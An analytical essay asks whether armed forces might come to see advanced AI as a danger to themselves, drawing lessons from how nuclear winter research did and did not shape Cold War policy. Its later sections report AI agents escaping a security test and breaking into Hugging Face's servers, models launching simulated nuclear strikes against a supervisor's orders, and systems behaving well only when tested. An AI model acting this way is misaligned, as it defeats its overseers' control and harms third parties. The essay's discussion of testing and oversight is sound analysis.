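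The scientists' politics cannot fully explain this result, because a nuclear weapons laboratory had already reached a similar conclusion. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal study that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California completed in August 1983. Its researchers considered a war with about 6,300 warheads and found that smoke could block at least 90 per cent of the sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and cool continental interiors by up to 30°C. They stressed the uncertainties but thought their findings broadly agreed with those of TTAPS. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder and a champion of missile defence, looked for ways to refute the theory but eventually conceded that he could not rule it out.

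Sagan argued that an attacker trying to disarm the other superpower would have to destroy more than 1,000 missile silos, as well as bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. With two or three warheads for each target, that would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, more than the 500 to 2,000 that he very roughly estimated could cause a climatic catastrophe. He concluded that a large first strike would be "tantamount to national suicide", even if the victim did not retaliate, because winds would bring the cold and darkness to the attacker within about ten days.

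Nuclear strategists already used the term "Doomsday Machine" for a device that would destroy everyone if a war began. Sagan observed that such a machine deters only people who know about it, so he thought nuclear winter would make a first strike less likely only if political leaders understood it. This gave him a reason to seek as much publicity as he could.

Sagan's inference had a weak point, because the smoke comes mainly from cities and an attacker might aim only at silos surrounded by farmland. Sagan replied that many military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, were close enough to cities or forests to start great fires. But he also saw that armed forces could switch to small, very accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding. These would start few fires, and several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. He called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike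 weapon". A country might also keep its attack just below the threshold for nuclear winter and hope that its victim would not dare to retaliate for fear of crossing it. Proof that a weapon endangers its user may therefore lead to weapons that are safer to use, which could make war more likely.

### Nuclear autumn and the later studies

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show how winds would spread the smoke unevenly or how the oceans would warm the coasts. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published results from a three-dimensional model in "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The cooling in their model was much milder, more like autumn than winter. They considered human extinction extremely unlikely and saw much less support for a sharp threshold.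 They still thought that cold, fallout and the collapse of basic services might together threaten more people than the explosions did. The results weakened Sagan's argument about suicide, though crop failure could still deprive a country of any real victory.

Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others returned to the subject in 2007 with far better models. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) explains that one of these simulated the atmosphere together with the full oceans over ten years, which nobody had done before for a nuclear war. The new models again predicted winter-like conditions after a large war. Researchers also found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploded over cities in India and Pakistan could put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and disrupt farming around the world.

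In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated how many people would go hungry after a nuclear war. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

| War in the model | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
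| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Major powers, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the last case, crops would supply about 90 per cent fewer calories within three or four years. However, the cold could harm other countries more than those that fought. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 million tonnes of soot, the cold would reduce those two countries' calories from crops and fish by less than 10 per cent. The nuclear powers further north, including the United States, Russia and China, would lose between 30 and 86 per cent. The climate effect therefore gives India and Pakistan a weaker reason to avoid war than Sagan's argument suggests, although it gives other countries a strong reason to stop them.

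Xia's team took the amount of soot as given, so its results don't settle whether so much would reach the stratosphere. The main doubts come from Los Alamos, the other large American weapons laboratory. In 2018 a team there simulated the fire from one explosion in detail and used the result to represent a war with 100 explosions. It estimated 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that Toon's group used. But in the simulation most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small.

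Robock, Toon and a colleague objected to the choice of location. According to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), the Los Alamos team had modelled the area around a country club in Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense city, so the team probably underestimated the amount of fuel. But it also assumed that all the carbon in the fuel turned into soot, which the National Academies committee considered a large overestimate. Toon's group assumed 20 grams of soot for each kilogram of fuel, but measurements from burning buildings suggest about 8.

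Researchers at Livermore simulated fires with low and high amounts of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When they assumed that 10 kilograms burned on each square metre, the soot soon disappeared and the world did not cool. When they assumed 160 kilograms and 100 simultaneous firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Hamburg had around 150 kilograms of fuel per square metre when it burned in a firestorm in 1943, while one survey of American cities found averages of only 14 to 21. Those averages are too low for a typical firestorm, but city centres hold much more fuel, and ordinary wind-driven fires can sometimes send smoke into the stratosphere.

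The National Academies committee described four plausible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended that several teams run them through different models. It did not try to settle the dispute with its own modelling. It found that the greatest physical uncertainties were in the fires and their smoke, and that many earlier studies had assumed wars larger than today's arsenals would allow. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. New work often does not resolve this disagreement. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, starts from existing simulations with 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot.

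A war that burned hundreds of city centres would probably cool the world enough to cause a terrible famine, since even modest cooling badly damages crops. It is still unclear whether 100 small bombs would cause one.

### The response in Washington and Moscow

The US government took the theory seriously enough to study it but did not change its policies. Defense secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (March 1985) that the effect was possible but very uncertain. He argued that it strengthened the case for the government's existing policies of deterring the Soviet Union, modernising American weapons, negotiating reductions and developing the missile defences of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

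The Pentagon had wanted a missile shield and more accurate missiles before anyone there had heard of nuclear winter. There was some logic to using nuclear winter as an argument for both, since a working shield would stop warheads before they started fires, and more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. But officials found that the discovery supported everything they were already doing, so it probably did not influence them much.

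Palomar, a consulting firm, wrote a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency on what the nuclear winter theory meant for deterrence, targeting, new weapons and civil defence. It warned that moving people from cities to the countryside might not improve their chances of surviving in the long run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. That undermined the existing evacuation plans, but the report was not official policy. In 1988 a study by several government agencies predicted severe disruption of food production and distribution, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

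Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, he recalled a nineteenth-century summer that a volcano had ruined, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. But he already had reason to fear nuclear war more than a year before the TTAPS paper. In February 1982, officials briefed him on the American war plan. According to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*, the briefing papers predicted up to 80 million American losses in a Soviet attack. That April, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

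By the end of 1983, the Soviet scientists Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow had already run a crude three-dimensional simulation in which temperatures over much of the world fell by 15 to more than 40 degrees. In December 1984, American intelligence analysts wrote that they understood the Soviet research fairly well and knew what Soviet leaders said about it in public, but not what they privately believed. The analysts listed dilemmas the leaders would face if they came to take the danger seriously, and signs that might show they were doing so. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* reproduces the assessment.

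The best evidence that the research influenced a leader comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In an interview in 2000, he said Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He had no obvious reason to invent this, and he was best placed to know. But he was speaking about fifteen years later, and retired politicians tend to remember their motives as nobler and simpler than they were. He also had strong economic reasons to seek arms control, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had shown him what radiation from a single reactor could do.

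### Arsenals and war plans

Nuclear arsenals shrank after 1983. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the world total fell from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. This seems to fit the idea that governments had learned how dangerous their weapons were.

The timing of the cuts in nuclear weapons suggests that their main cause was something other than nuclear winter research. The Soviet Union kept adding warheads until about 1986, three years after the TTAPS paper. The deepest cuts came after 1989, when the Soviet alliance and then the Soviet Union itself collapsed. By then, many scientists had accepted that the original forecast was too severe, and alarm about nuclear winter had faded.

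The size of the cuts also suggests that the research did not have a strong influence. Sagan wanted arsenals small enough that no war could cross his threshold. But the 1991 strategic arms treaty allowed each superpower 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and even under New START's much lower limits, the two countries together had enough deployed warheads to cross that threshold. Negotiators aiming for a number that was safe for the climate would have set lower limits. The research may have made Gorbachev more willing to negotiate and increased public pressure on both governments, but large reductions would probably have happened without it.

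War plans would be better evidence than warhead totals, because planners who believed Sagan should have stopped aiming at targets in or near cities. The little that is publicly known suggests that they did not stop. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden found that American planners had for decades calculated damage from blast but not from fire, which they thought was too hard to predict. So they chose targets without estimating the fires that would produce the smoke. Specialists developed a way to include fire damage, but the government dropped the work in the early 1990s. Its purpose was to predict how thoroughly a bomb would destroy its target, not to reduce the soot reaching the stratosphere.

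American officials removed thousands of weapons from the war plan around 1990, during a review under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. They did so because they had found that the plan assigned more warheads than necessary to many targets, often by a wide margin, and because the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, not because of the climate. Much about American targeting is still secret, and even less is known about Soviet plans, so either country may have changed its plans in response to nuclear winter research without disclosing it. Leaders in both countries heard the finding and some cited it, but nobody has shown from the public record that it changed a war plan.

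### Why the finding was easy to discount

Nobody can test a theory of nuclear winter without fighting a nuclear war. Sagan admitted this in 1983, noting that the experiment could be done only once. Volcanoes and forest fires give hints about what smoke does in the stratosphere, but they don't show how much smoke a burning modern city would produce.

The scientists also helped their critics by announcing the theory at a public conference in Washington on 31 October 1983, more than seven weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical magazine article, dwells on this early publicity. Sagan also explained the science to a general audience and argued for deep cuts in nuclear weapons in the same article. He had good reason for urgency if he was right, but people who disliked his policy could dismiss his physics as part of a campaign. GAO's *Nuclear Winter*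 (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the controversy had polarised opinion on both the science and the policy.

Then the forecast became milder, going from nuclear "winter" to "autumn" in three years. Scientists normally revise their first estimates, and the Livermore results suggest that the original idea was broadly sound. But an official with no time to follow the models could easily conclude that the scare was over. Because the result comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers, a sceptical official could also choose reasonable-looking values that made the problem disappear.

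*Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of a 2024 report by James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper of Johns Hopkins University, describes a later sharp fall in official interest and research funding, and a national security community that neglects the danger. The United Nations had not carried out a broad study of the subject since 1988 when, in December 2024, the General Assembly set up a panel, now with 21 scientists, to examine the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* records that only France, Russia and Britain voted against it. China voted in favour, and the United States and the other nuclear powers abstained. France and Britain also reportedly tried to persuade their NATO allies to vote no. A government can have other reasons to oppose a UN panel, but these votes do not suggest much eagerness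 to find out whether using its own weapons would ruin its country.

The most important reason is probably that governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attacks, and a weapon can do that even if using it would be suicidal. Nuclear winter makes a large first strike look worse, but it does not make disarming safer for a country whose rival stays armed. Some strategists could even welcome the finding, because the prospect of a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent. The theory was about the danger of using nuclear weapons, whereas some of the feared dangers of advanced AI would begin when a state built it.

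Sagan's argument also left a difficulty unresolved. If the smoke from a large attack makes it suicidal, a large retaliation is suicidal too, because it would add more smoke. A leader who fully believed in nuclear winter might therefore doubt that an enemy would strike back, and find a small attack more tempting. A government that relies on deterrence has a reason to play down the danger in public, whatever its officials believe in private, because it must convince its rivals that it would fire back even if doing so made its own famine worse.

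## Could armed forces come to see advanced AI as a danger to themselves?

A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without being launched, but AI is useful only when it runs. An army would therefore gain nothing from a system it thought too dangerous to use. Officers and officials already know that AI carries risks. Most of these risks make them want better AI, and only one gives them a strong reason to want less of it.

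### Four kinds of danger

The most familiar danger is that a system fails in combat. A program that recognises tanks in summer may miss them in snow. An army that finds such a fault usually retrains the program, tests it harder or uses it only in the conditions where it works. It thinks less of that product, but the failure may be a reason to spend more on AI.

An enemy might also slip false examples into an AI system's training data, steal the model to study its weak points, or paint vehicles in patterns that confuse it. Armed forces have faced similar problems with radio for a century. They kept using it and responded with codes, secrecy and backup systems.

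AI might also turn a crisis into a war, because software on both sides could react before the leaders had time to talk. One country's engineers can't remove this danger alone, since it also depends on the enemy's software. Rivals therefore both have a reason to accept limits, but the limits can be narrow. If two governments keep people in charge of their nuclear missiles, they have dealt with much of the worst case and can go on using AI for nearly everything else.

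Finally, a system might escape its makers' control and resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. Only this danger closely resembles a weapon that destroys its user, because it could ruin the owner even if no enemy acted. A more capable system might be both more useful and more dangerous to the country that built it. In a game where two states each choose whether to build or hold back, this kind of risk could make them stop if both thought it high enough.

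An officer may not be able to tell these dangers apart. If a drone attacks the wrong column, the cause could be a fault, sabotage or something stranger. The officer will probably assume it was a fault, because faults are common.

### What leaders have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some form of this commitment, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The United States and China gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to let software launch its missiles.

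AI could also be used in the work that comes before a launch decision. Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a joint command network covers nuclear command and communications, and relies on AI to interpret incoming information. A president could make the final decision but base it on a warning that an AI model had prepared.

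Presidents Trump and Xi went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only detailed account comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions of the agreement. In one, people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that hunts for tanks by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. An officer who approved a long list of targets without reading it would arguably satisfy both.

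Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week. Both leaders evidently think they can promise human involvement and keep competing.

The strongest official language about losing control comes from China. Three days before the summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) on the problems of governing AI worldwide. Qing warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing also warned that command systems leave less time for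 decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

The proposed remedies are much milder than the warnings. Qing wants AI to remain under human control at all times, but also calls it a strategic technology, wants industry to have room to experiment, and never proposes slowing down. Because the major powers distrust one another, Qing would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings. For autonomous weapons, Qing proposes a long-term dialogue.

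jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, but adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks before the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *Qiushi* does not speak for the armed forces, however. In the military journals that RAND reviewed, Chinese officers worried about scarce data and inadequate algorithms, which are problems for engineers.

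### What officers think

Surveys of military personnel measure whether people would follow AI's advice, which is a narrower question than whether they fear AI. In the largest recent one, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real program for choosing targets. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), participants tended to distrust the program, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. This contradicts the common fear that soldiers will trust such programs too much, a habit known as automation bias. The distrust fell when the researchers added features that explained the program's advice.

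The Israeli result is hard to reconcile with +972's report that an officer in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each name. Participants in an experiment have more time, are not fighting a war and know that researchers are watching, so the experiment may show how they think they should behave.

In a May 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were less likely to trust the algorithm too much and better at judging when to rely on it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none had yet commanded soldiers in combat, so the result is weak evidence about generals.

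Kahn and colleagues also explain why an officer might worry about trusting AI too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer. Armies that study such cases will try to help their officers better judge a machine's advice, and may well end up using more of that advice.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment on what makes senior officers trust AI in strategic decisions. Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary systems with different features. They trusted a system more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose and left people some control. International oversight also raised their trust, which suggests that some officers would welcome limits. But officers sometimes support adopting a system they do not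 trust.

The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, also warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk", and concludes that leaders who combine new technology with disciplined command will have the advantage. Meanwhile, senior Pentagon officials are pushing for wider use of AI tools, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

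### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also asked language models to make decisions in imaginary crises. The newest study, published in August 2026 by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

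The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of these answers, but almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. A commander might worry more about the models' inconsistency. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Google's Gemini, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, so consistent advice is not necessarily safe. The researchers did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better.

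In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

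| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only through accidents |

No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one.

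The same GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen's team. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that chose a nuclear attack on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in roughly 27 per cent of games that long. The rest may come from competition, since each game had a winner and a loser. Testing a model with single questions can therefore make it look much safer than it would be as an adviser in a long crisis.

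Earlier studies had similar results. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which some of the 12 models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this. In a 2024 study, five older models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

An officer could accept all of these results and conclude only that language models should be kept out of nuclear decisions. In most of the games, the models did what the researchers asked, even if in alarming ways. Only the 2025 study found outright disobedience, and that was in a simulation.

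### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to see the limits of their ability, but had not given them direct access to the internet. The agents used a flaw to get online, worked out that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

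The agents were pursuing their assigned task by a route their makers had ruled out, apparently with no intent to harm anyone. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, compares them to exam candidates who climb out of the room to search the teacher's drawers. Zhong takes the danger seriously but insists that the answer is to govern AI faster, not to stop developing or using it. He also blames the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

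The break-in could raise a general's estimate of both the danger and the value of AI agents. It showed that a leading company could not reliably contain its own agents, which should worry anyone planning to connect such agents to a command network. It also showed that the agents could break into another company's servers without anyone guiding them, an ability many cyber commanders would like to have.

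In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of monitoring advanced AI systems and making them act as their makers intend, according to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026). If he is right, no supplier can guarantee that an army will be able to control the most capable models it buys.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has worried more about its suppliers' control over AI than about AI escaping human control. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven targeting system, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, The Next Web reported the following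 month. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation.

The Pentagon reasonably worried that a company could change or restrict a military system in the middle of a war. But the restrictions Anthropic wanted were meant to prevent dangerous uses, and the department treated the company's power to impose them as the danger. In the Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理*, Zhou Li (2026) points out that American forces had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran while their government called its maker a risk, and sees this as a sign of deep contradictions in Washington over who controls AI.

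The dispute suggests that the department cares a lot about control. If it will not accept a model that a company's staff could influence, it should object even more to a model that nobody can fully control. Its January memo's tolerance of imperfect alignment and its later request for AI computing centres suggest that it has not yet applied that reasoning. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have also partnered with leading AI companies to build military tools on those companies' models.

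### The request to pause code-breaking research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has been more willing to slow AI research. In private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The agency asked them to pause and wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated with it, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

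VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters reported the same day that all three had (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November.

The request was partly a precaution. American banks and government departments also depend on encryption, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. The agency also published a warning and told organisations how to upgrade their systems, which it would be unlikely to have done if it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses.

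Other proposals look more like an attempt to keep an advantage. The NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users could do, and first access for itself to any important finding. An agency that wants to read foreign messages has a reason to learn about weaknesses early and tell few people. The two motives are compatible, and the agency's job includes both.

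On either reading, officials feared that AI would work too well for somebody else, and the Pentagon reasoned in much the same way about blinding lasers in 1995. That is different from fearing that a system will escape its makers, and it implies that the government rates the technology very highly. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The reasons are not public, so officials may have feared the models, spies or criminals.

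Still, the pause shows that governments can slow work they consider important. Three companies stopped promising research at their government's request, though China had made no commitment in return. But the pause covered only one line of research at private companies, and a codebreaking agency has little reason to stop its own work.

### Why the warnings are harder to use than nuclear winter

Nobody has an agreed method for calculating the chance of losing control of AI, whereas the scientists who predicted nuclear winter could set out their forecast in quantities that critics could check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of losing control completely at 10 to 20 per cent, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks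 that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. These are personal judgements about the risk to humanity as a whole, but a general would need to know the chance that his own country's next system would escape control.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked similar from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts accept.

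Many of the people who warn about AI work for companies that sell it. Huxiu's *AI发展警告* (2026) points out that Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology. Fang Shimin's *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had broken into, compared AI companies' warnings to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. But the sceptics have interests too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both called the danger exaggerated, and both had made fortunes from technology. If generals ignored everyone with a stake in AI, they would have few experts to consult.

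Safety research that makes AI more reliable and harder to hack also tends to raise its military value. The explanations that reduced distrust among Israeli soldiers might prevent some wrongful strikes, but they would also make officers more willing to use the program. Sagan similarly warned that accurate, burrowing warheads might make a first strike safer for the attacker. If researchers also solved the problem of control, they would remove an army's best reason to hold back, along with much of the danger.

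Nuclear winter scientists could not test their theory without a nuclear war, but AI researchers can put a model in a closed environment, give it a task and see whether it obeys. Although the July incident showed that such tests carry some risk, it also produced a kind of evidence that those scientists never had.

### What might convince a general staff

A sceptical general staff would want evidence from its own people. Its engineers could test the systems it planned to buy during a realistic exercise, without relying on the supplier. They could cut a system's network access, change its goal partway through or order it to stop, and record how often it carried on with its original task anyway.

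One failure would not convince officers that advanced AI is a danger to them, since they would treat it as a fault. Suppose a command system worked around an order to stop in 1 exercise out of 200, and the engineers corrected the fault. If each later version failed less often, the sceptics would be right to see an ordinary engineering problem. But if more capable versions failed more often, in ways the testers had not predicted, a general could no longer count on the next upgrade to fix the problem. The testers would also have to rule out that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. If they wrote down their predictions beforehand, the results would be harder to explain away.

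The results would have to concern something the armed forces value. Officers can easily regard a break-in at a company as that company's problem. They would pay more attention if a system disrupted their own communications, hid information from its commander, or kept a weapon running after being ordered to shut it down.

Rivals would need to believe the evidence too, because a general who feared the technology might still want to build it if the enemy was going to. Neither side would accept the other's word, but laboratories in the United States and China could run the same tests on their own systems, much as American and Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions about nuclear winter with their own models. They could share the test methods without sharing the AI systems. The "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned after Shenzhen would be a natural place to start, though the two governments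 have not yet decided what they are.

A serious accident would probably persuade more officers than any experiment. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. But an accident large enough to leave no doubt that AI caused it might be too large to recover from. A smaller one might look like a software fault or an enemy attack, and each government would be tempted to blame the other.

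Even a general staff convinced that advanced AI endangered its own forces would probably object first to particular features, such as a system's freedom to copy itself to other computers or to change its own code without approval. It would lose little by giving those up if a more controllable system did the job almost as well. The choice would be much harder if nobody could reliably switch off the most useful systems.
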